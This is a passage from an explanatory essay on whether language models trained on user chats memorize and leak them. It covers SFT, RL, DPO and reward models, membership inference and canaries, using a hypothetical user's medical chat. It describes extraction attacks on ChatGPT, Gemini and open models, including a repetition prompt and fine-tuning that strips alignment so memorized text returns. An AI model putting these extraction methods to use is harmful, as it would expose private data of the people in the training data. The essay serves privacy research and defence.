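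RL is much less effective at removing what a model has already memorized during SFT. In a separate run, Nano-1 memorized 319 lines of code during SFT. After RL with other data, between 43% and 47% of them were still memorized, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. The abstract's claim that examples stay memorized "in the majority of cases" is therefore slightly overstated for these lines. The penalty mattered a great deal for the personal-looking paths, which the fine-tuned model reproduced in 54.8% of its completions. RL left that rate unchanged under the strongest penalty, but lowered it to 46.8% under a weaker one and 12.6% under the weakest.

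A weak penalty also makes it easier for the model to memorize the prompts used in RL. Pappu and colleagues tested this by giving the model 50 tokens of a prompt and checking whether it produced the next 50. Even with the weakest penalty and 70 passes over the data, it did so for fewer than 0.5% of prompts. In a shorter run, a tenfold higher learning rate nearly doubled the share of prompts memorized. That share stayed below 1% with the larger Gemini Pro, and with ordinary English as well as code.

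A developer therefore can't minimize both problems at once by adjusting the KL penalty, although the memorization left over from SFT seems to be a much larger problem. If a model was trained on Nadia's chat during SFT, later RL may weaken its memory of the chat but can't be relied on to remove it.

### Direct preference learning

Models trained with IPO memorized about twenty times as many lines of code as the model trained by RL with a reward model. The comparison isn't clean, because the IPO models were from the Gemma family and the RL model was Gemini Nano-1. The IPO models also memorized hardly any file paths, though SFT on the same programs led to a 50% rate, and Pappu and colleagues don't explain why. I would trust the direction of the difference between IPO and RL more than its size.

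Separate evidence for that direction comes from Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, who compared DPO with PPO, the classic RL algorithm in RLHF. They used membership inference, which asks whether a given example was in the training set, and scored each preference pair by how far training had moved the two replies apart:

$$\Delta\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

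If training doubled the probability of the preferred reply and halved that of the rejected one, $\Delta\rho$ would be 2 − 0.5, or 1.5. DPO trains the model to widen almost exactly this gap, so it is a sensible quantity for the test to measure.

The usual measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a random training example gets a higher score than a random example from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. For Mistral-7B trained on questions and answers from Stack Exchange, the AUROC was 0.93 after DPO and 0.52 after PPO.

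The rejected replies alone could also be used to detect DPO's training data, with an AUROC of 0.76. In Nadia's case, the rejected reply is the coffee advice. DPO makes that reply less likely, so nobody would recover it by prompting the model for probable text. But someone who already had the reply and the model from before DPO could treat an unusually large drop in the reply's probability as a clue that the chat was in the training set.

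The gap between DPO and PPO nearly vanished on an easier task, in which the preferred replies were the positive film reviews. Mistral-7B's AUROC was 0.56 after DPO and 0.51 after PPO. The model could distinguish preferred from rejected reviews more than 90% of the time within the first fifth of a pass through the training data, so learning individual examples would have helped little. Judging medical advice is probably more like judging Stack Exchange answers, because the better reply depends on the details.

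Feng and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. PPO keeps sampling new replies, whereas DPO trains only on the fixed set in the data, so the upper bound on DPO's error with new prompts has an extra term. Comparing upper bounds can't prove that DPO overfits more, so the experiments are better evidence.

Direct preference learning is popular because it is simpler than RLHF, but a developer may well use both. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of OLMo 2, whose training data is public. Its developers ran SFT on 939,000 examples, then DPO on 378,000, then RL on 29,900. Someone assessing the privacy of such a model has to examine the earlier stages as well as RL.

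### Why some models repeat their RL prompts

After recovering SFT data from OLMo 2, Barbero and colleagues used the same technique to recover RL prompts from Open-Reasoner-Zero, which its developers had trained with PPO from a Qwen 2.5 base model. The researchers gave the model only the formatting text that opens a conversation and had it generate text 100,000 times. It consistently produced a question, some reasoning and an answer. Some of the questions matched training prompts word for word, including one that asked for the quotient of two polynomials.

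They then measured the likelihood of the training questions before and after RL. Many had become more likely, and some had gone from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. Taken at face value, the model should now generate such a question about once in 100,000 attempts, up from once in 100 billion. The researchers call the increase surprising and don't settle what causes it.

This could be consistent with the low rates in Pappu and colleagues' study, because Barbero and colleagues report that the model repeated "a number of" training samples, but not what share. Their training set had 142,770 questions, so a model could recite about 700 of them at a rate of only 0.5%.

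The material was also different. Mathematics questions of this kind are common on the web, so the base model may already have known some of them. In Barbero and colleagues' SFT experiment, models were much more likely to memorize samples when similar ones had appeared in earlier training. The Python programs were new, and comparison with the control model would have excluded most lines that a model could produce without training on them.

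After RL, the model has learned that a mathematics problem belongs in that position, which should make every such problem more likely, including ones it never trained on. Some of the rise in likelihood may therefore come from this general learning rather than from memorizing particular questions. Measuring similar questions left out of RL would separate the two effects, but the comparison covers only training questions.

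RL may also cause memorization when the model restates the prompt. In the polynomial example, the model begins its reasoning by restating the whole problem. RL rewards the entire reply when the answer is right, so it also makes the restated problem more likely. This is speculative, and OpenAI's copying experiments suggest that repeating text from the prompt usually teaches a model little about that text.

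Liu and colleagues describe DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty. If a weaker penalty leads to more memorized prompts, the memorization rates measured in models trained with the penalty may be lower than the rates in models trained without it.

Familiarity is the most reassuring of these explanations for Nadia. Many people have written about palpitations and antidepressants, but her dose and her mother's age at death are unlikely to match anything the model has already partly learned.

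### What RL leaves behind

The cleanest comparison of SFT and RL uses the same data for both. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2-7B on 640 mathematics prompts, including 64 test problems, and held out another 64. They then tried to tell the two sets of 64 apart by how well the model predicted the written solutions. The AUROC was 0.908 after two passes of SFT, but 0.494, about chance, after the same exposure in RL.

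RL had still changed the model. Its accuracy on the training prompts rose from 54.9% to 71.8%. It also became worse at predicting the written solutions, but by the same amount for both groups. Dai and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how closely the training signal is tied to the example's text. The SFT loss was computed on the whole solution, while the RL reward was based only on the final answer.

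This principle explains most of the pattern in the code experiments, where SFT and IPO put the logged text into the assistant's loss and the reward-model route didn't. It also means RL is not inherently safe. Dai and colleagues found a clear signal when the reward encouraged a model to reconstruct particular texts. A developer who scored new replies by their similarity to a logged reply would presumably bring back some of the risk of SFT.

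Even ordinary RL leaves traces in a model's behaviour. In the same experiment, accuracy on the 64 training problems rose from 14.1% to 17.0%, while accuracy on the 64 others fell from 13.2% to 8.8%. Liu and colleagues combined changes in accuracy with changes in wording and identified training prompts with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.84, while tests based on the likelihood of particular texts mostly scored below 0.6. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) uses another trace, which is that the model's answers become less varied.

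These methods can show that a developer used a prompt, but they don't recover its text, so the investigator must already have it. The method from Liu and colleagues also requires the model's weights from before and after RL, and a way to check answers automatically, which isn't possible for Nadia's question.

RL does make models memorize their own replies. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six open models to answer trivia and reading-comprehension questions. The models reasoned at length before answering, and 25 to 55% of the sentences in that reasoning contained something false. If the final answer was right, RL rewarded the whole text, including the false parts.

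The researchers turned the falsehoods into multiple-choice questions and tracked how often the models picked them. The rate rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points for falsehoods in rewarded replies, compared with 0.17 points for falsehoods the models had produced on questions outside the training set. The models learned falsehoods they had immediately retracted almost as well as the rest. The effect was strongest on hard questions, probably because the advantage formula gives a lone correct reply among four an advantage of 1.7, but gives each of three correct replies only 0.6. A small KL penalty reduced the effect by only 0.52 points.

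The result weakens the idea that training on a model's own replies keeps users' information out of the model, although picking a falsehood from a list is easier than writing it unprompted, and none of the questions concerned private individuals. If a logged prompt names someone, the model may guess at that person's illness or motives, and a high score would reinforce the guess along with the useful parts of the reply. These guesses would include both false claims and true facts that the user never shared.

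### What reward models memorize

The reward model trains directly on users' choices, so it has more opportunity to memorize them than the assistant does. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied this in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, using two collections of conversations in which people chose between replies. PRISM has about 1,400 users and 57,900 preference pairs, and the English part of COMMUNITY has about 770 users and 137,000 pairs.

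They trained the same small reward model on 25 subsets of each collection. Each pair was in 20 subsets and missing from five. They split the data by user so that a model couldn't learn a person's taste from one conversation and apply it to a held-out one. They adapted Feldman's memorization score to measure how much a pair's presence in the training data raised the reward model's probability of agreeing with the user.

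Strongly memorized pairs were rare. The reward model could get most pairs right without having seen them. It mostly memorized pairs in which the user had strongly preferred one reply, though it would be better for it to learn general rules for these obvious cases and memorize the subtle ones. The loss function may explain this, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two replies' scores widens. Widening the gap from 3 points to 6 cuts the loss from 0.05 to 0.002 without changing which reply scores higher.

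The reward models also memorized quirks of how the data was collected. PRISM's replies came from 21 assistants, and the strongest predictor of memorization was which assistant wrote the reply. The reward model learned to recognize the style of the popular assistants and had to memorize the cases where a user preferred an unpopular one.

In COMMUNITY, memorization was high for users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found that these users did not differ from others in English proficiency or choice of topics. Almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment designed to include more people with less education. The reward model wasn't given anyone's education or recruitment date, so it must have learned the pattern from users' messages and choices.

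A filter that removes names and addresses wouldn't stop this kind of leak, because the information lies in how a group of people write and what they prefer. The leak is also much less specific than a recited phone number, and the experiment doesn't show that anyone could recover an individual's details from the scores.

The reward models relied too heavily on simple signs of quality when scoring pairs outside their training data, favouring longer replies and replies that complied with the request. They had to memorize the exceptions, such as a refusal or a one-word answer that the user had preferred. RL can pass these biases on to the assistant even when it passes on none of the training text.

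The findings are correlations, and the scores for individual pairs are noisy because only five runs excluded each pair. The measured features explained 33 to 39% of the variation in memorization. Most of the runs used a model with only about a billion parameters, though a smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

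## Can conversations be extracted from a finished model?

A memorized conversation can harm someone only if it comes out of the model. Extracting it requires access to the model, and people have very different levels of access. Most can only send it messages, either in a chat window or from their own software through an API. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples without showing them the weights. If a model is open, anyone can download the weights and run it however they like.

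Prior knowledge also helps an attacker. In an untargeted attack, the attacker searches the model's output for real training data. In a targeted attack, the attacker already knows part of the text and tries to extract the rest. For example, a colleague who knew that Nadia took sertraline could use that fact to try to extract more of her conversation.

### Chat access

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini from late 2023 and early 2024. The researchers began with a standard method, giving GPT-3.5 Turbo random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and checking whether it continued with copied text. Copied passages made up only 0.02% of 50 million tokens of output, compared with at least 0.85% for a related model that OpenAI hadn't trained to hold conversations. On this evidence,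 chat training might have removed the memorized text or only hidden it.

A different approach showed that much of it was still there. The researchers gave the model a repetitive task, which it kept up for several hundred words before producing unrelated text. Most of that text was nonsense, but some was training data. About $200 of queries produced 27,171 different memorized passages. The longest was over 4,000 characters of a website's terms of service. Of 15,309 outputs from this attack, 9.5% contained a phone number or email address.

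OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so Nasr and colleagues counted a passage as memorized only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched a nine-terabyte collection of public web text. The count is therefore a lower bound, and the method couldn't have detected a private chat if the model had reproduced one.

The attack no longer works, and its effectiveness varied between models. Gemini 1.5 Pro also drifted off the task, but $113 worth of queries recovered passages from only 23 documents. The open models the researchers tested drifted too, but almost never produced memorized text. The attack still showed that a model can recite almost nothing in normal use and yet have memorized a great deal.

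### Repeated tries

Most tests of memorization give the model one try and have it pick the most probable token at every step. Assistants usually pick tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a different reply each time. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore ask how likely a text is to appear at least once in several tries. If its probability on each try is $p$ and there are $n$ tries, the answer is

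$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a model has probability $p$ of producing a text on each try, the chance that the text never appears in $n$ tries is $(1-p)^n$. A text with a probability of 0.001 therefore has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 tries, and a 99% chance in about 4,600. Researchers can calculate $p$ without running these tries by multiplying together the probabilities that the model gives to each token of the text, which takes a single query.

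Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open models whose training data includes emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of 10,000 emails and checked whether it produced the next 50. The model with 2.8 billion parameters did so for 1.3% of the emails when it always picked the most probable token. When it sampled tokens randomly and had as many tries as needed, the rate reached 9%. For the model with 12 billion parameters, the rates were 3.1% and 16.1%.

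One example shows why the single-try test misses so much. Always picking the most probable token reproduced the first 36 tokens of the passage correctly, then failed because the next correct token ranked second. With random sampling, the whole passage had a 16% chance of appearing per try, so an attacker would need about six tries on average.

A model might produce almost anything with enough tries, so the researchers ran the same test on emails that the 2.8-billion-parameter model hadn't trained on. Of the training emails, 4.4% had at least a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 tries, compared with 0.3% of the unseen ones. The unseen emails came from a spam collection and may have been harder to predict, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

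The attacker still has to recognize the right answer among hundreds of wrong ones. A phone number can be easy to check, since the attacker can call it. A random code may stand out because it appears more often than the others. If the model gives the right six-digit door code once in 1,000 tries, the code should appear about ten times in 10,000, while most wrong codes will appear once or never. Nadia's dose is harder to identify. Fifty milligrams is a common dose of sertraline, so the model would probably suggest it for almost anyone, and seeing it often would reveal little about her.

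Limiting the number of queries reduces the risk. Hayes and colleagues found almost no text that an attacker could be nearly certain of extracting in fewer than ten tries. In that case, the single-try test overstates the danger.

### Access to the model's probabilities

Some services return the probability of each token along with the text, which helps an attacker decide which outputs to believe. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of access in the experiment closest to real customer conversations. It studies bots that book restaurants, hotels and trains. After each message, the bot writes a short structured summary of what the user wants, called the dialogue state. For example, it might record a request for a table for three at 19:00 in an expensive Chinese restaurant in the north of town.

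The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MultiWOZ, a public collection of 8,438 dialogues, using LoRA to limit overfitting. In the untargeted attack, the model generated 10,000 dialogue states without being given a conversation. The researchers removed duplicates, ranked the rest by membership-inference scores, and kept the top 100. With existing ranking methods, up to 67% of the individual values in those states, such as a restaurant's name, and up to 26% of the full states appeared in the training data. The researchers' own ranking method, which corrects for phrases to which the model assigns high probability in any context, raised these figures to 76% and 42%.

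In the targeted attack, the attacker gave the bot part of a real dialogue state and let it fill in the rest. Precision reached 100% for single values and more than 70% for full states in the best case.

These figures give the share of the attacker's best guesses that were right, not the share of users whose details leaked. A value also counts as right if it occurs anywhere in the training set. Almost any collection of bookings will include "Friday" and "two people", so a bot that had memorized nothing could score well on such values. The full states are better evidence because the combination has to match, but those from the untargeted attack typically contained only two or three details. The targeted attack is more worrying because a stranger who knows where someone is having dinner might be able to get the time and their train home from the bot.

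Oddly, knowing more of the state made the attack less precise until the attacker had about six details. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to repetition within a conversation. The bot rewrites the whole state at every turn, so in a ten-turn dialogue the training data can contain the user's opening request ten times and the last request only once. If a developer trained on a summary or memory notes that an assistant keeps updating, the training data could repeat early details in the same way.

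The users' messages could not be extracted, because the bot was trained only to write what came after them. This agrees with OpenAI's experiments on reply-only training. Those experiments also suggest that a bot should barely memorize values it can copy from the user's message, which seems to conflict with the high scores here. The repetition might explain the conflict, or the scoring might, since it counts lucky guesses.

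Keeping a fine-tuned model's weights secret may not protect its training data if the service reveals the model's output scores. SAFR AI's 2024 paper *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs* reports recovering more than half of the training set from fine-tuned models using only those scores.

### Fine-tuning through an API

An attacker who can fine-tune an assistant can undo some of the training that keeps it from reciting text. Nasr and colleagues did this through OpenAI's public API for GPT-3.5 and with special research access for GPT-4. They used 1,000 texts, giving the first few tokens of each as the prompt and the whole text as the reply, which taught the models to continue documents instead of holding a conversation. It cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4. They then prompted each model with 1,000 random snippets and counted the outputs that contained a memorized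 passage:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on public documents | After fine-tuning on passages extracted earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.3% | 10.2% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 11.5% | 20.5% |

The count excludes anything in the fine-tuning texts, so the models must have learned these passages earlier. Few of them were personal, with GPT-3.5 producing only four phone numbers or email addresses and GPT-4 producing two. In a targeted version, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the openings of book excerpts and toxic web texts, and it correctly continued about 4% of them for at least 50 tokens.

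Cooper, who worked on that study, explains that this kind of fine-tuning disables or changes the model's alignment, the training that makes it behave like an assistant. The memorized text was already in the weights before the attack. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, could observe this directly in Llama 3.1 405B because Meta published its weights from both before and after assistant training. The earlier version readily reproduced passages from books, while the assistant version hardly did. After the researchers fine-tuned the assistant version on Haruki Murakami's novels, it could again reproduce most of the memorized text from other authors' books.

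The effect also occurs with personal data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, trained small models on names and email addresses from Enron, then on unrelated text until the models recalled fewer of the addresses. They had each model guess some addresses, picked the 50 it gave the highest probability, and fine-tuned it on those. The attacker supplied no real addresses. GPT-2 Medium recalled 42 of 100 addresses before this fine-tuning and 63 afterwards. It still recalled about 57 when the researchers used only names that weren't in the original data.

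In the control, a copy of the model that had never trained on the 100 addresses got 13 right both before and after receiving the same fine-tuning adjustments, presumably because people's work addresses often follow from their names. The fine-tuning must therefore have helped the first model recover something it had already learned. It seems to work by restoring the model's tendency to answer a name with an address, because the gain disappeared when the fine-tuning questions didn't mention anyone's name.

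A developer therefore can't assume that a chat is gone just because the model stopped reciting it after later training. Deliberate suppression was more effective in this study, where the attack recovered almost no additional addresses after Li and colleagues used an unlearning method that trains the model against specific ones.

### How long does a match have to be?

Claims about extraction depend heavily on what counts as a match, as the dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* shows. Liu and colleagues reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. They got this figure by giving the model a summary of each excerpt, generating 100 replies, and marking every run of five or more words that also appeared somewhere in the book.

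Cooper objected that five words are far too few, since the usual minimum is about 37. A phrase like "two cups on the table" could appear in both a book and a model's reply by coincidence. The summaries also supplied names and events in their original order, so a good writer could match some phrases without having memorized anything. After fine-tuning on artificial stories, which was supposed to extract almost nothing, GPT-4o still "covered" 19% of *The Handmaid's Tale*. Cooper wanted the researchers to repeat the test on books published after the models' training, which would show how much coverage arises by chance.

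A revised version of the paper breaks the coverage down by length of match and largely supports this criticism. When models fine-tuned on one author were tested on others, 77% of the covered words were in matches of only five to nine words. But matches of more than 50 words covered 69% of *Coraline* in GPT-4o's output, which can't be coincidence. The revision also adds comparisons with unrelated books, and Liu and colleagues say these show that chance would produce much less coverage than they found.

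Lowering the minimum is a poor way to catch short secrets in chats, because with a five-word minimum, "call your prescriber in the morning" would count as a leak. Comparing the model with one that never saw the text works better, as it did for the email addresses.

### Access to the weights

Anyone who has a model's weights controls its entire input, including the formatting that marks whose turn it is. Developers usually introduce this formatting in post-training, which is why Barbero and colleagues could extract post-training data, such as the RL questions, by prompting with the formatting alone. The model then generates the user's message as well as the assistant's reply.

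They also tried this on OLMo 2 13B and its 939,000 SFT examples. They first compared 100,000 outputs with the training set character by character and found that, by the usual standard of 90% similarity, the model had memorized a negligible amount. They then generated a million outputs and compared them by meaning, using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They conservatively estimated that character-by-character matching had missed at least nine-tenths of the extractable data.

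In one case, OLMo wrote what most people would call a copy of a training example, a multiple-choice question about powers of 12 and 6. Only the wrong answers and a few words of formatting differed. The two texts scored 0.70 for string similarity but 0.99 for similarity of meaning, above the researchers' threshold of 0.95.

The researchers also tested whether the extracted data was useful by filtering it into about 930,000 examples and fine-tuning the smaller OLMo 2 7B on them. On most benchmarks, the resulting model did about as well as one trained on the original data. For example, it scored 60.5% instead of 61.2% on a broad test of knowledge, though it was clearly worse at following precise instructions. Developers often train new models on the output of existing ones, so a chat recited by one company's model could end up in another company's model without anyone intending it, and the user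 might never have heard of that model.

Matching by meaning is less suitable for measuring privacy. A conversation that changed Nadia's dose and her mother's age at death would still be very similar in meaning to the original, but it would no longer reveal those facts about her. Many training examples are also variations on a theme, so a model that had learned the theme could closely match one by chance. A test against similar examples held out of training would show how often this happens. But string matching would miss an accurate paraphrase of Nadia's secret, which can do just as much harm.

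The experiment covers only open models. The attack doesn't apply directly to ChatGPT, because an ordinary user can't remove the formatting that the service adds to a message. Barbero and colleagues say that a user might be able to imitate the formatting, but they leave the question to future work.

An attacker might also have a redacted copy of the training data, perhaps from a court case or a partial leak. Wang and Asokan tested this by fine-tuning their blank-filling models on 10,000 Enron messages for five passes, then having them restore missing details from the text on both sides. The models recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as many details as they did from the preceding text alone. One model, LLaDA-8B, restored 40.5% of the missing email addresses. An ordinary left-to-right model of similar size restored 35.9% from the text before each address, and more when the researchers used the text after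 it to rank the model's guesses. Publishing a redacted dataset is therefore riskier if a model trained on the original is also available.

### Mathematics problems and private disclosures

Many of the clearest examples of extraction from post-training data are mathematics questions, and private disclosures are likely to be harder to extract. Mathematics problems are more familiar to the model from earlier training. They often come in several versions, which Barbero and colleagues found also seemed to make memorization more likely, whereas a private disclosure may occur in only one chat.

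Predictable links also make extraction easier. The addresses that Li and colleagues recovered were mostly related to their owners' names, and the attack became much less effective when names and addresses were paired at random. The link between Nadia's name and her dose is just as arbitrary.

An untargeted attack also tends to find typical text. Suppose a model given a blank opening would produce Nadia's conversation once in a billion tries. A million tries would have about a 0.1% chance of producing it, while a common type of mathematics problem could appear hundreds of times in the same outputs. Any personal details that did appear would be hard to verify, whereas a researcher can look up a mathematics problem in a public training set.

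None of this makes private details safe. OpenAI's canaries were random codes with no relation to the names beside them, and models still memorized them after enough repetition. In training, an address that a user pastes into fifty chats is a lot like a mathematics problem that appears in fifty versions. An attacker targeting one person can also greatly improve on the billion-to-one odds by supplying the opening. If the prompt already contains Nadia's name, her medication and the start of her complaint, far fewer continuations are plausible, and the real one may be among them. People who already know her are best placed to do this, and they may be the people she most wanted to keep the information from.

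### Evidence from production assistants

None of these studies reports recovering a private consumer conversation from a deployed assistant's weights. The passages extracted from ChatGPT and Gemini matched public web text, the dialogue bots learned from a public research collection, and OLMo's post-training data was also public.

This is only weak evidence that such conversations can't be recovered, since a comparison with web text would miss a recited chat. Assistants can also invent convincing conversations, so an outsider who obtained something like Nadia's chat would need her or the developer to confirm it was real. Developers can investigate this much more easily because they have the logs. They could run these attacks on their own models and search the output for users' chats.

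The published attacks on production models also targeted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations behind current assistants. Newer models may be larger, trained on more conversations and better defended, so the reported extraction rates may no longer hold, but the problem may still exist.

Strangers have already been able to read other people's chats through a search engine, without extracting anything from a model. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that privacy involves more than memorization, cites reports that Google had indexed conversations with ChatGPT and that 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's assistant, were exposed on Google.

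## Can anyone tell whether a given person's chats were used?

Extraction reveals that a developer trained on a text only if the model recites it. Membership inference can work without recitation. The tester already has the text and checks whether the model predicts it suspiciously well. A user might do this to find out whether a developer kept a promise not to train on their chats, and a developer might do it to check a model before release. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) treats these as different problems because only the developer has access to the training data.

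Sometimes just knowing that a person's data was used for training reveals something private about them. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) attacked classifiers built with Google's and Amazon's commercial training services. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, so showing that a person's record was in it would also show that the person had been in hospital. Membership in a general assistant's training data reveals much less, because so many people use these assistants. It would reveal a lot if the model had been trained only on chats from a depression helpline.

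### From a loss to a verdict

Training on a text lowers the model's loss on it, so loss is the obvious thing to measure, but a low loss alone is weak evidence that the text was used. Any competent model has a low loss on "Thanks, that's really helpful", and a model may still have a high loss on a message full of drug names after training on it.

The tester therefore needs reference models, which are similar models trained with and without the text. Suppose the assistant's average loss on Nadia's opening message is 2.1 per token. The reference models that trained on the message average 2.2 and the others average 2.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. The strongest tests compare how well the two groups explain the observed loss $\ell$:

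$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{trained on the text})}{p(\ell \mid \text{not trained on the text})}$$

If the losses in each group follow a bell curve, $\Lambda$ is about 20 here, so a loss of 2.1 is about 20 times as likely from a model that trained on the message as from one that didn't. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) is based on this ratio.

The tester then sets a threshold for $\Lambda$ and flags every text above it as training data. The false-positive rate is the share of texts outside the training set that the test flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of training texts that it flags. Researchers usually fix the false-positive rate at a low level, such as 1% or 0.1%, and report the true-positive rate at that level.

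AUROC, the measure used in the earlier comparisons of DPO and PPO, can understate the privacy risk. A test that identified a tenth of the training texts with certainty and guessed about the rest would have an AUROC of only 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing, yet the people whose texts it identified would have no protection.

Even a test with a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 candidate chats were in the training data, a test with a 10% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 10 of those 100 and 999 of the other 99,900. A flagged chat would therefore have only about a 1% chance of having been in the training data. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise that to about 50%, if the true-positive rate stayed the same.

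The starting odds matter just as much. If half the candidate chats were in the data, about 91% of the chats the original test flagged would have been in it. Nadia can't easily work out her own starting odds, because developers don't disclose what share of eligible chats they train on.

### Strong tests on language models

LiRA takes a lot of computation because the tester must train many reference models. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) did this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, for GPT-2-style models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They used more than 20 billion tokens of C4, a public collection of web text. Methods that need less computation had left it in doubt whether such an attack could work. This one did, but in practical settings its AUROC stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

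Hayes and colleagues also found no simple relationship between the success of these attacks and other measures of privacy, so a model that resists membership attacks may still be vulnerable to extraction.

This result is for pre-training, where each text is a tiny part of the dataset. Post-training data can be much easier to detect, as the earlier results for SFT and DPO show. But a test based on the loss would probably miss a chat that the developer used only as an RL prompt.

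An outsider is also in a much worse position than these researchers. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can train dozens of near-copies of their assistants to use as reference models, and a chat window doesn't show the probabilities needed to calculate a loss. Weaker attacks don't need reference models, but Hayes and colleagues describe the success of these attacks as close to arbitrary.

### Pooling everything one person wrote

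To find out whether a model trained on a person's chats, rather than on one particular chat, a tester can combine evidence from many of the person's texts. Kandpal and colleagues introduced this approach, called user inference, in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023). The tester needs only query access to a fine-tuned model and a few samples of the person's writing, which don't have to come from the training data. Nadia's employer, for example, could use her work emails. People tend to repeat the same phrases, names and concerns, so a model trained on her chats may have become slightly better at predicting her other writing too.

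Averaging scores across a user's texts makes small differences easier to detect. If training shifts the score for each text by only 0.3 standard deviations, a test on one text would have an AUROC of about 0.58, rising to 0.86 with 25 texts and 0.98 with 100. These figures are too optimistic because they assume independent errors, whereas a person with a very ordinary style will get misleadingly good predictions on every text.

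Kandpal and colleagues report that they could tell whether a person's texts had been used for fine-tuning on a variety of datasets, sometimes with near-perfect accuracy. The people most at risk were those who wrote unusually, who contributed a large share of the data, or whose texts had identifiable features in common, such as the same address pasted into fifty chats. Three measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it: removing a user's duplicate texts, limiting each user's contribution, and applying differential privacy to individual examples, which limits how well any membership test can do.

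I think this attack is more worrying for chat logs than the single-text test. Someone who wants to know about Nadia is unlikely to have a copy of her chat, but her family, colleagues and anyone she emails regularly have plenty of her writing. But the attack has only been shown to work on fine-tuned models, and one person's share of a large assistant's training data is tiny.

### Why a high score isn't proof

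*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that Nadia could not use a high score to prove in court that the developer trained on her chats. She would have to show that such a score would be unlikely if the developer had never trained on them. That requires a false-positive rate, and measuring it requires examples of how the model would behave without her data. She can't create these examples, because she doesn't know what else is in the training set and can't retrain the model.

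Substitutes for this missing control tend to differ from the original texts in other ways. Nadia might compare her chats from before she opted out of training with her later ones. But the later chats may mention newer drugs, newer products and a different stage of her life, any of which could change the loss. The test might then measure when a chat was written rather than whether it was used in training.

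Membership tests also frequently flag texts that are merely similar to a training example, as Rezaei and Liu found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022). They conclude that a test can identify a group of similar examples that the model has memorized, but can't reliably show which of them the model trained on. They imagine an investigator presenting a membership test to a jury, and the accused company responding with the test's error rate on similar texts. Many people ask assistants about palpitations and antidepressants, so a company could use this defence against Nadia.

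The tests are still useful to a developer, which has the training data and can hold back some chats at random to create a proper control group.

### Planting a canary

Users can create a control too, if they act before training. Zhang and colleagues recommend canaries because choosing a canary at random replaces the missing retrained model. If Nadia picks a four-digit code at random and types it into a chat, the other 9,999 codes are the control. Because she picked the code at random, a model that never trained on her chat has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ranking it first. She doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data.

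Several weak canaries can add up to strong evidence. Suppose a user plants one code in each of 20 chats and later ranks each code among its alternatives. If the model wasn't trained on her chats, each code has a 50% chance of landing in the top half, and the probability that at least 18 do so is about 0.02%. Such a result would be convincing even if the model had memorized none of the codes well enough to write them out.

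She would need to record the codes with someone trustworthy beforehand, so nobody could accuse her of choosing them after seeing the results. She should also test from a different account, since an assistant with a memory feature might retrieve the code from its saved notes. The ranking requires either access to the model's probabilities or many queries. Because a privacy filter may well remove anything that looks like an account number, random combinations of ordinary words might survive better.

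A negative result would be only weak evidence that the developer hadn't used her chat. The developer might have used it only for RL, or might have trained only on replies that copied the code from her message, which left almost no trace in OpenAI's experiments.

Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof. A data owner can watermark texts before releasing them, for example by choosing secretly and at random between equivalent wordings, then test whether the model assigns higher probability to the chosen versions. This is more practical for a publisher than for someone typing on a phone. The other kind is extraction, where the model reproduces a long, unpredictable passage that it would be very unlikely to produce by chance.

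### The enzyme dispute

All of these methods look for traces of particular texts. In autumn 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and a biologist based in Denmark raised the harder question of whether a model had learned an unpublished idea.

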